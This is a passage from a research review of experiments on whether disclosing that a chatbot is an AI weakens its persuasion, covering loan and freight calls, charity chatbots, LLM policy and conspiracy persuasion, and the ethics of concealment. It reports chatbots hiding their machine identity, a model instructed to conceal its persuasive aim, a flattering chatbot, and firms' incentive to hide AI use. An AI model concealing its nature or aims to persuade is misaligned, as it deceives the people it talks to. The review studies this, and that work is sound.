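Comparing the two versions that used both interjections and fillers isolates the effect of disclosure in the humanised chatbot. Disclosure lowered responses by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The final row of the table does not show this drop because its baseline is the plain voice, which already did worse than the humanised voice.

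A drop of 5.5 points is half of 11.1, so the more human voice might seem to have halved the cost. However, more than 90% of drivers responded to the humanised, undisclosed chatbot, and differences in percentage points tend to shrink near 100%. Comparing the odds of a response avoids some of this compression. The appendix gives logistic coefficients of −0.704 for disclosure in the plain voice and −0.623 in the humanised one:

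- Plain voice: *e* to the power −0.704 = 0.49, so disclosure cut the odds by 51%.
- Humanised voice: *e* to the power −0.623 = 0.54, so disclosure cut the odds by 46%.

The human-sounding speech brought in enough extra responses to make up for those lost to disclosure, but there was little sign that it made drivers mind the disclosure less. A company that has to disclose can use such a voice to recover the lost responses. It would get still more by using the same voice without disclosing, so it still has an incentive to hide that it is using a machine.

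YunYou Freight adopted the humanised speech after the experiment. Among 572 drivers whom the chatbot called both before and after the change, the response rate rose by 6.8 percentage points. There was no comparison group this time, so other changes at the platform may have contributed.

### Chatbots that always disclose

A chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still sell well. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) evaluated Javo, a sales agent from Tannenbaum's own company, on 100 commercial websites. Every AI agent in the trial introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On the sites that take orders or bookings, visitors randomly assigned to Javo, including those who never opened the chat, brought in 10.0% more revenue on average than visitors to the same sites without an agent.

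On 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with human staff. The similar rates are encouraging for firms that have to label their chatbots, but they exclude visitors who read the greeting and decided not to chat. Such refusals were one of the main ways disclosure reduced sales in the loan calls. The trial also didn't include an unlabelled Javo for comparison, so the label may have reduced sales without the trial detecting it.

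Comparing AI with human callers doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure either. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI callers were substantially worse than humans at getting late borrowers to repay. Such a gap can reflect skill, voice or the borrower's sense of obligation, as well as knowing that the caller is an AI. The five field experiments in Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, are far larger, with 123,946 chatbot calls, but they varied the voice and its tone rather than disclosure.

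Two experiments from 2026 disclosed a commercial motive rather than a machine identity. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. Adding a "Sponsored" label and warning people in advance only slightly reduced the share who chose a promoted product, to 55.5%. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had a chatbot recommend one of two virtual index funds, one plainly worse than the other. Promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and the chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Participants in both experiments were knowingly using a chatbot to help them choose, so the disclosures did not change who they thought they were talking to.

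Some early evidence on disclosure comes from a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues of repeated cooperation games, in which two players both do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Bots had an advantage over human players but lost it once people knew they were playing with bots. Tannenbaum cites the study as evidence of a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. The result suggests that disclosure can change how people treat a machine even when it isn't selling anything, although choosing a move in a game is very different from donating to charity.

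### Charity appeals after Jessie

Since Shi and colleagues' 2020 experiment, there has been less evidence on disclosure in charity appeals than one might expect from the number of studies, because two later experiments with charity chatbots varied the chatbot's style but not whether it disclosed that it was a bot.

In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 76 university students, about 19 in each of four conditions. They say they varied the chatbot's humanlike features instead of its identity because recent rules require companies to disclose their bots. Half of the students met "Benji", which had a robot avatar and claimed to have worked for an animal rescue charity for two years. The others met a chatbot with no name or history. Within each group, the appeal was either emotional or logical. A researcher in another room typed all of the chatbot's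 lines from a script.

Benji's name and backstory did not increase willingness to donate, and they made attitudes towards the chatbot worse. However, the donation measure left little room for an increase. The researchers told students that they would enter a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of this they would like to give. Almost 82% pledged the full $10, which was easy to do because they probably wouldn't win it. The sample also excludes participants who failed a check on whether they had noticed the chatbot's features, leaving 76 of the original 86. This is a milder form of the problem that undermined the reduced Jessie sample.

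In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people recruited online talked with an optimistic or a pessimistic chatbot that was raising money for animal welfare. Some first saw a happy or a distressing AI-generated picture. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more but gave it no more money, and those who saw no picture gave the most. The donations were fictional, but the gap between trust and giving is still a reason for caution, because several studies of disclosure measure trust and infer from it what people would do.

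Research on charity advertising has tested a different kind of disclosure. *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation* (Baek, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports three studies in which some participants learned that AI had generated a charity's advertisement. In the first, disclosure led to less favourable attitudes towards the advertisement, apparently because people found it less credible. The second found a weaker effect among participants who thought of AI as more humanlike, and the third linked lower credibility to weaker intentions to donate. These outcomes are attitudes and intentions, not actual donations. The disclosure also concerned who made the advertisement, and people may object to a synthetic picture of a hungry child because it could misrepresent the charity's work. That objection doesn't apply to a chatbot giving accurate facts.

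The registration of a University of Bern trial, *Donations in the digital age* (2025), describes participants who earn real money by counting zeros and then decide how much of it to give to charity. They enter the amount in a form, tell a chatbot or tell a person in a live chat, and they know in advance which it will be. To make the chat partner's identity believable, the researchers offer people in the human group an optional live call with their partner and let those in the chatbot group test the chatbot by asking it for a poem. The researchers planned for 519 participants.

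The researchers expect people to give most to the human and least through the form. If they are right, charities will learn how a disclosed chatbot compares with the alternatives. But they won't learn how much disclosure reduces donations, because every group that talks to a chatbot is told it is one.

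## Does an AI label weaken persuasion by a large language model?

In most experiments so far, an AI label on its own has made little or no difference to how much large language models change people's opinions. In the loan calls, by contrast, disclosure removed most of the sales. The best evidence on AI labels comes from the British experiment in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which measured attitudes before and after live conversations and had enough participants to show that any effect of the label was small.

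### Three versions of one chatbot

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults each chat with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. They told the model to win support for the policy using facts and evidence, and to hide that aim. They introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

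The three groups differed only in what they saw on screen. The first saw a plain chat window. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card where they read that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's aim and instructions added. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

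| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The first two groups differed by half a point. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the difference was 0.06 points.

### Why the equivalence test matters

An ordinary significance test would provide little information here. It measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the label had no effect, and a difference can be unsurprising just because a study is small. With about 94 participants instead of 1,500, the standard error would have been roughly four times as large, and a difference of 0.06 points would still not have been significant. But in a study that small, the label could have removed three-quarters of the chatbot's effect without the researchers detecting it.

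Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the label has an effect of at least a certain size. Before collecting data, they set that size at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They then tried to reject both possibilities, using the estimate of 0.06 and its standard error of 1.23:

- A fall of 3.7 points or more: (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 = 3.06
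- A rise of 3.7 points or more: (0.06 − 3.7) / 1.23 = −2.96

Rejecting both hypotheses at the 5% level requires the first figure to be above about 1.645 and the second to be below −1.645. Both figures meet these thresholds easily, so the experiment provides evidence that the label's effect was small, which a non-significant result alone would not provide.

The equivalence bound was a fall of 3.7 points, or 29% of the chatbot's effect, so a label that removed a quarter of the persuasion could still have counted as equivalent to no label. The data support a tighter limit. The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.97 points to a rise of 2.08, so the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the effect.

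The main limitation is that most participants could tell they were talking to an AI without the label. When the researchers asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98% of the unlabelled group said an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of that group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. In the group with the AI label alone, 97.8% recalled it. As with Jessie, the experiment can't show how people react when they learn that a partner they thought was human is a machine.

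Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive, reasoning that a label would be most likely to matter when the persuader was strong. They tested only one model and one style of argument. The label's estimated effect was +1.1 points on the less persuadable half of the policies and −0.8 on the rest, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Adding the chatbot's aim and instructions to the AI label reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). But the card combined several facts, any of which could have produced the drop. Participants may have been especially put off by learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. They also had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas people contacted by a real campaign can refuse at the start. If many people would refuse, the campaign would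 lose more than the 6.8-point drop measured here.

### Written messages with no obvious author

A label is more informative when people can't guess who wrote something. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

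Without a label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought AI had written it. The label therefore changed many people's beliefs about who wrote the message, unlike the labels in the British experiment and on Jessie.

The AI label made no clear difference to persuasion. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and this effect was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The article reports no equivalence test, but the interval excludes a fall of more than about 18% of the average effect.

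Dividing the label's effect by the share of people whose belief it changed, about 64%, gives a rough estimate for those people alone, ranging from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 3.1. This instrumental calculation, which was useless for Jessie, assumes that the label works only through belief. That is doubtful here because the label also called the AI an expert. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and messages labeled only "AI-generated" might have persuaded less.

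The AI label was 1.04 points less persuasive than the human one, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the people who had not believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. But they dropped 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so this result has a milder version of the problem with the reduced Jessie sample. Age was the only one of the five background characteristics they examined that mattered, with older participants responding less well to the AI label than to the human one.

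Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual messages may be persuasive whoever the author is. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-generated article also influenced people's reasoning, whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. One likely reason is that people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and it loses that value if AI made it. A written argument, however, can be just as sound if AI wrote it.

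### Presenting the model as a human

Other researchers have compared an AI label with a false suggestion that the persuader is human, rather than with no label, and their results conflict.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts would reject. The final sample was 955 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers introduced it as either an AI or an "expert", and in half of the conversations under each label, they prompted the model to write more like a human.

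People's confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and their confidence in other beliefs fell by 5. Boissin and colleagues varied both the label and the style, and they found no significant difference between the AI and expert groups.

They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. It favoured a model without the label or the writing style by more than 500,000 to 1. This is weaker evidence about the label alone than it appears, because the larger model had six extra terms, including the writing style and all the interactions, and a Bayes factor penalises every unneeded term. Unlike an equivalence test, it also doesn't set an upper limit on the size of the label's effect.

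The presentation was only partly convincing. In their final comments, 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the other 34% wrote too little to tell. The researchers had never explicitly said the expert was human. Excluding the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result, although Boissin and colleagues acknowledge that selecting people by a belief measured afterwards is a problem. People were also more likely to drop out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

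Interviewed by Dolan (2025) for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautioned that the source of an argument could still matter in other settings. Health may be one of them. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory each participant believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the researchers presented the model as an AI, and by about 13 when they presented it as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

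This is the clearest evidence that an AI label can weaken persuasion by a large language model, but it has a serious weakness. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the group's average drop in confidence in the conspiracy theory from 13 points to about 9, close to the 7 in the AI group. The gap would have disappeared only if they had become about 5 points more confident on average. The human label may well have had an advantage, but probably a smaller one than reported.

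The effect of a human label is also hard to separate from the effect of an expert label. In *Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 study of 1,690 Americans with at least one false or unsupported belief, Goel and colleagues presented ChatGPT as itself, as an expert or as a fellow survey respondent. The expert label reduced people's certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not differ significantly from the fellow-respondent label in this way. This suggests that expertise mattered more than being human. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), Goel warns that if trust in AI declines, campaigns will have more reason to label AI messages as human.

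### A labelled bot in a group discussion

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, tested a chatbot that had no side to argue. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing online whether healthcare should use AI. The chatbot, called Alex, interrupted three times with an argument that nobody had raised. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, the researchers varied whether Alex appeared as a moderator or a participant, and whether its name tag included "AI".

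The experiment's main outcome was how many different arguments people expressed, which measures whether they took up new ideas rather than changed their minds.

| Alex's role | Arguments per group, no AI label | Arguments per group, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| No Alex | 15.4 | – |

The label made no significant difference in either role. However, the unlabelled moderator added 2.0 arguments and the labelled one 1.2, so the label could have weakened the moderator's effect considerably without the study detecting it. Both moderators lowered people's ratings of how representative the discussion was, by almost exactly the same amount.

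### Trust and liking are separate outcomes

A label can make people think less of a chatbot without making the chatbot less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes studies in which people rated a source as less competent, or an argument as less persuasive, when they knew that AI was the author. In one of these studies, people thought less of the source but were just as willing as before to use the AI's advice.

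In the British experiment, the AI label affected neither persuasion nor liking. Equivalence tests ruled out a change of more than 5.2 points out of 100 in how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, and of more than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in how manipulative they found it. When people also saw the aim and instructions, they felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot than with the AI label alone.

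Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied a chatbot that flattered people. They had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Above the chat, participants saw one of four things:

- no banner;
- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human;
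- a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong;
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither warning significantly changed participants' willingness to make amends or how they judged their own behaviour.

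Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's perceptions of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The data don't support this conclusion for people's judgements of their own behaviour. The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, but the confidence intervals for the two warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right. The estimated reductions, 0.08 and 0.09, are also not much smaller than the drop in perceived objectivity, which the researchers treat as real. The evidence that warnings don't meaningfully improve making amends is stronger, at least for the harsher warning, where the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

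In three other studies, researchers told people something more specific about the AI. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, presented the same model to 403 Americans as either American or Chinese. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before it tried to correct their views on economics. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively.

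| What people learned | Effect on persuasion | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was Chinese, not American (Liu and colleagues) | None detected | Less trust in its intentions and integrity before the chat, no change in trust in its abilities |
| The AI was biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison, strongest warning) | 28% smaller | Less trust in AI chatbots generally |
| Language models can have instructions to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% smaller | No significant change in trust in generative AI |

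The first study found lower trust but no detectable loss of persuasion. In the last study, persuasion fell and trust did not change significantly. However, the two studies asked different questions about trust. Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI as a whole, and someone can become wary of one conversation without changing their opinion of the technology.

In one of their experiments, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the model would argue for. This reduced attitude change by 3.5 points compared with no warning, which was not significantly different from the 3.2-point reduction with the general warning alone. A reason to suspect a persuasive motive may therefore be enough to weaken persuasion, but the words "AI chatbot" don't give people that reason.

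## Why do the disclosure experiments disagree?

Disclosure cut the loan company's chatbot sales by about 80%, while most opinion experiments found that an AI label had almost no effect. The results differ partly because of what people believed without the label. Almost none of the loan customers suspected they were dealing with a machine, whereas almost everyone in the British policy experiment already knew they were.

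### How much belief can a label change?

Suppose a label works only by changing whether people think they are dealing with a bot. Its average effect is then:

effect of label = (*B*₁ − *B*₀) × *d*

*B*₁ is the share of people who believe they are talking to a bot when there is a label, *B*₀ is the share who believe it without one, and *d* is how much that belief changes the outcome. If *d* is −10 points, a label that convinces one more person in every hundred lowers the average outcome by 0.1 points.

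The table applies the same assumed −10 points to four experiments. These are percentage points for donations and purchases, and points on a 100-point scale for attitudes.

| Experiment | Believed "bot" or "AI" without a label | With a label | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity chatbot, 2020 | 65.7% | 63.9% | +0.2 |
| British policy chatbot, 2026 | 98% | 99% | −0.1 |
| Written policy messages, 2026 | 31% | 94.6% | −6.4 |
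| Loan calls, 2019 | About 3% | Up to 100% | Up to −9.7 |

The last row assumes that the disclosure convinced every customer.

In the charity experiment, the label barely changed whether people believed they were talking to a bot, so it could hardly have affected donations by changing that belief, however much people dislike bots. Even if believing they were talking to a bot cut donations by 50 percentage points, the formula would predict that the label changed donations by less than one point, and in the wrong direction.

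The policy experiment left just as little room for an effect through *d*. A fall of 3.7 points, the equivalence bound, would require *d* to be −370 on a scale of only 100 points. The result in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* still bears on other ways a label might work. It suggests that prominently reminding people of something they already know does little to protect them.

Researchers usually ask people after the conversation whether they believed they were talking to a bot. Someone who realizes at the eighth message that Jessie is a bot counts as having believed it, but has already heard most of the appeal. A customer who hears the disclosure in the first sentence, by contrast, can act on it immediately. The share of people who believe they are talking to a bot when they decide may therefore be lower than the survey suggests.

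The change in belief can't be the whole explanation. The label on the written messages convinced most of the people who would otherwise have been mistaken or unsure, yet the messages persuaded about as well as they did without it. So *d* must have been much closer to zero for these messages than for the loan calls.

### Presenting the same model as a human

Researchers can test *d* more directly by telling some people that the model is human. This lowers *B*₀, so the groups' beliefs differ widely even when people would easily recognise an unlabelled chatbot.

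In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 45% of the people who were told they were talking to an "expert" clearly thought it was a human, and 21% suspected an AI. If everyone in the AI group believed the label, the share who thought they were talking to a human differed between the groups by 45 to 79 points, depending on what the remaining 34% thought. If *d* is −10, that difference would produce a gap of 4.5 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the policy experiment. Boissin and colleagues found no significant gap, so their result is better evidence than the policy result that belief matters little.

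Ballot and colleagues did find a gap. The human label reduced belief in health conspiracies by 5.9 points more than the AI label did. They analysed only people who accepted the human label, so this gap is almost a direct estimate of *d*, at about −6, though leaving out people who doubted the label probably made the estimated effect too large.

These experiments compare the truth with a false claim to be human. That makes them a stronger test of belief but a poorer guide to disclosure rules, because a company that doesn't disclose can simply say nothing. If most people would recognise the bot without a label, requiring one would have little effect even if *d* were large.

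### Why an average says little

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 measurements of how consumers respond to AI, from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. On average, consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to humans (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29).

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. It is narrow because there were so many studies. The prediction interval describes where the true effect in a new comparison would probably fall, and it runs from −1.20 to 0.78. Its width comes mainly from real differences between effects, whose variance was 0.249. Adding the squared standard error of the average gives 0.251, the square root of which is 0.50:

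−0.21 ± 1.97 × 0.50 = about −1.20 to 0.78

If the effects follow a normal distribution, about a third favour AI. Differences between effects reported in the same article account for 56% of the variance, so knowing which research team ran a study wouldn't narrow the range much.

The average also isn't a direct measure of the effect of disclosure, because nearly all the measurements compare AI with a human rather than a labelled AI with an unlabelled one. In 81% of them, the human was an expert, and the average effect was −0.27. When the human wasn't an expert, it was 0.01. The studies date from 2002 to 2023, and only 21 of the 440 measurements came from field settings, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of labelling a current language model that is trying to change someone's mind.

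*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) faced a similar problem in comparing language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, but sampling error could not explain about three-quarters of the variation between results. Model type, conversation format and topic didn't explain it individually. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance between studies, but that required about five coefficients for only 12 results, and a regression that flexible can fit noise. There are too few disclosure experiments, and they differ too much, for a regression to explain their disagreement any better.

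### Hanging up or staying to listen

The freight calls provide the best evidence that the chance to leave matters. Disclosure reduced the share of drivers who responded but not the share of all drivers who were willing to take a load. Among those who did respond, Xu and colleagues found that willingness was 7.5 percentage points *higher* with disclosure. The approximate rates show why:

- Without disclosure, about 35 of every 100 drivers were willing and 85 responded: 35 / 85 = 41%.
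- With disclosure, about 36 were willing and 74 responded: 36 / 74 = 49%.

Disclosure could produce this increase without persuading anybody if most of the drivers who left would have refused the load anyway. A researcher who looked only at completed conversations would then wrongly conclude that disclosure made the chatbot more persuasive.

Researchers pay people to finish opinion experiments, which discourages them from leaving. In the British policy experiment, only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card left before the chat began. None of the opinion experiments described so far tested how many people would refuse an unpaid conversation after seeing an AI label.

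However, customers hanging up explains only part of the drop in purchases. Loan customers who stayed on the line after early disclosure still bought less than half as often as those who never heard the disclosure.

### Acting or reporting an attitude

People might act on a dislike of bots only when their choice involves real money, as it does when they buy something but not when they move a slider. The loan calls fit this idea, but the charity experiment doesn't, since participants gave up real pay and the label had no clear effect.

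Reviews of the wider research don't settle the matter. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) found that people favoured AI more in their reported attitudes than in their behaviour. In Zehnle and colleagues' data for *Not all AI is created equal*, resistance was slightly weaker in studies that measured actual behaviour (−0.14) than in the rest (−0.23), though the difference wasn't significant. The paper's abstract reports that effects shrink overall as studies become more realistic, but the average effect was no smaller in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21).

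The clearest test would measure both an attitude and a costly action, such as donating, after the same conversation. Shi and colleagues collected donations and asked about future giving, but their label didn't change whether people believed they were talking to a bot, so the comparison can't show whether that belief affects one measure more than the other.

### Social pressure or evidence

A bot label should matter more when people agree in order to please someone or avoid embarrassment than when they agree because of the facts. Shi and colleagues suggested that people who thought Jessie was human felt pressure to promise generous donations. The British policy chatbot, by contrast, made about two checkable factual claims per message, and people can consider a fact no matter who supplies it.

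Research on conspiracy theories supports the second half of this explanation. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, a language model still reduced conspiracy beliefs under most of the changes researchers made to the conversation. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, cites that research as showing that most of the effect comes from the model's factual content.

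But the result from Ballot and colleagues doesn't fit this view well, because the model had the same instructions under both labels. Participants rated the partner labelled *AI* as more threatening to their freedom and self-image, and as less neutral. The researchers had expected the *AI* label to work better, since people might worry less about losing face in front of a machine. In a statistical model, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the human label's advantage. However, participants gave these ratings after the debate, so those who had changed their minds may have judged their partner more generously.

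Evidence can also become less persuasive when people distrust whoever presents it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias weakened a model's corrections of economic misconceptions, and participants who saw the strongest warning rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Plausibly, an AI label matters when it gives people a reason to doubt the evidence, which it may do for health advice but not for most policy arguments.

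None of these experiments compared a bot that used only facts with one that used only social pressure, each with and without a label. Jessie used both facts and social pressure.

### Voice, quality, time and place

Disclosure could hurt a more capable bot either more or less than a weaker one. More people mistake a capable bot for a human, so disclosure changes more beliefs, but people may also mind less that a competent persuader is a machine. Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger resistance to AI that performed worse than humans (−0.53) than to AI that performed better (−0.11). Yet the loan chatbot sold as much as the company's best callers only when it did not disclose that it was a bot. The freight experiment combined disclosure with a more human-sounding voice, not a more capable persuader. No experiment here varied both disclosure and the persuader's competence.

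Attitudes to AI have also changed. The average effect in Zehnle and colleagues' data was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards, which fits the large loss in the loan calls. Ballot and colleagues suspect a more recent change in the opposite direction, as disappointing experiences and bad publicity make people warier of language models. That might explain why they found an effect of the label when Boissin and colleagues hadn't, but the topics also differed. Publication dates can also be misleading, since the freight results appeared in a 2026 journal issue but the calls took place no later than 2022.

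Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which doesn't obviously explain why the largest loss was at an Asian lender. Zehnle and colleagues found no significant differences between America, Europe and Asia, though the region was missing for 186 of their 440 measurements. Nobody has run the same disclosure experiment in several countries, or repeated one after several years.

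The two experiments in which disclosure clearly changed what people did both used unsolicited voice calls from Asian companies. Without a text version of the same conversation, we can't tell how much the voice contributed. Comparing the two experiments suggests that voice and region aren't enough to produce a large loss, because the freight platform lost few or no willing drivers. The loan customers were deciding whether to borrow money, whereas the drivers committed to little by saying yes.

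## What safeguards did the researchers set, and what did participants agree to?

To compare disclosure with silence, researchers need some participants who don't know that they are talking to a machine. In the experiment with Jessie, the charity chatbot, half of the participants saw only a human name. Five of the six researchers who ran it had already co-written a 2019 paper arguing that people talking to a deployed persuasive agent should know what it is.

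### Five safeguards, three of them for deployed systems

Wang and colleagues included five safeguards in their 2019 paper:

- Designers settle on an aim that benefits the persuadee before they work on the agent's ability to persuade.
- People know what kind of system they are talking to, so that it doesn't deceive them.
- People can communicate directly with the human team behind the system.
- The team explains why it collects personal information and analyses psychological traits, and it gets active consent to use the data.
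- The team monitors conversations continuously, so that replies stay appropriate and non-discriminatory by both local and universal standards.

Active consent normally means a person has to do something to agree, such as ticking a box, and carrying on with the chat would not count.

Wang and colleagues introduced the point about openness with the words "when deploying the persuasive agents in real conversations", and the points about human contact and personal data follow on from it. Read literally, these three safeguards apply to a charity that puts a chatbot on its website but not to researchers testing one. But the experiment with Jessie was close to a deployment for someone deciding whether to give up $2. Jessie asked 790 people to give real wages to a real charity, and Shi and colleagues note that real deductions made the task much more realistic than role-play.

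In 2020, Shi and colleagues restated the principles more loosely. They called for "a good chatbot speaking well", adapting the Roman rhetorician Quintilian's description of a persuader as "a good man speaking well". Such a chatbot should benefit users and society at large, whereas Wang and colleagues had mentioned only the person being persuaded. The wider aim suits a charity appeal better because the money helps other people. But it protects the user less, because a designer can weigh a benefit to society against harm to the user.

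Shi and colleagues added that users should have accurate information, transparency, and the freedom to make up their own minds. They urged more caution with health and politics, such as vaccination and voting, but did not try to define the ethical limits. Researchers have since had language models argue about vaccines and politics.

### What the charity participants knew

In the 2019 study, both partners were human, so there was no bot to disclose. But persuadees knew only that they would talk about a charity, not that the researchers had assigned their partner to get them to donate. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the persuadee asks, "Are you connected with the NGO yourself?" The persuader says no and claims to want to donate, but doesn't mention the assignment.

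Participants knew about the charity and the possible donation. Shi and colleagues named the chatbot Jessie, a name in the style of Amazon's Alexa that a chatbot can use openly. They did not tell the unlabelled group that Jessie was human, although they call this group the "human identity" condition. By the end, about 280 participants across both groups believed they had talked to a person.

Participants in both studies first answered 62 questions about their personality, moral views, values and way of making decisions. The researchers turned the answers into 23 scores per person. Wang and colleagues wanted the scores so they could learn which appeals work on which people. Under their fourth safeguard, a team should explain this kind of purpose, but neither article reports whether participants knew about it.

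Shi and colleagues state that their institutions approved all study procedures, while Wang and colleagues mention no ethics review. Neither article, nor the appendix to the 2020 one, includes the consent wording or mentions a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants after a study what they concealed and why. Institutions that approve such studies normally require some form of consent, so Jessie's participants probably gave it. It is unclear whether they agreed to be misled, or whether anyone corrected the 280 who thought they had talked to a human, as the same group did for users in *Refine and Imitate*.

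The experiment also fits the autonomy condition awkwardly. Participants received their $2 only after finishing the task, and they could leave the chat only after ten turns or when Jessie closed it. Someone who refused the first request had to hear more appeals or lose the money. They could still enter $0 in private at the end, which limited the pressure.

### Why conceal anything?

If participants learn from the consent form that their partner is a chatbot, the group without a label knows it too, so the label can't change what participants believe about their partner. Knowing the purpose of a study can also change how people behave. Participants who realise that the researchers are testing for prejudice against bots might donate to show that they have none.

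Researchers sometimes overstate the need to hide that a persuader is an AI. They can measure how persuasive it is without hiding this, and need uninformed participants only when testing the effect of disclosure itself. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which the researchers told participants in advance that they would be speaking with AI. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland still moved by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

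Even then, researchers can choose how much to conceal. Ballot and colleagues falsely told some participants that the model was a student or a journalist, while Shi and colleagues left a word off a name tag. A milder option would be a consent form saying that the partner may be a person or a chatbot and that the researchers will reveal which at the end. This would probably have had little effect on the Jessie experiment, because most people recognised the bot anyway. The same warning could have ruined the comparison in the loan calls, where hardly anyone recognised the bot. Researchers therefore have the strongest scientific reason to conceal a bot when doing so misleads the most people.

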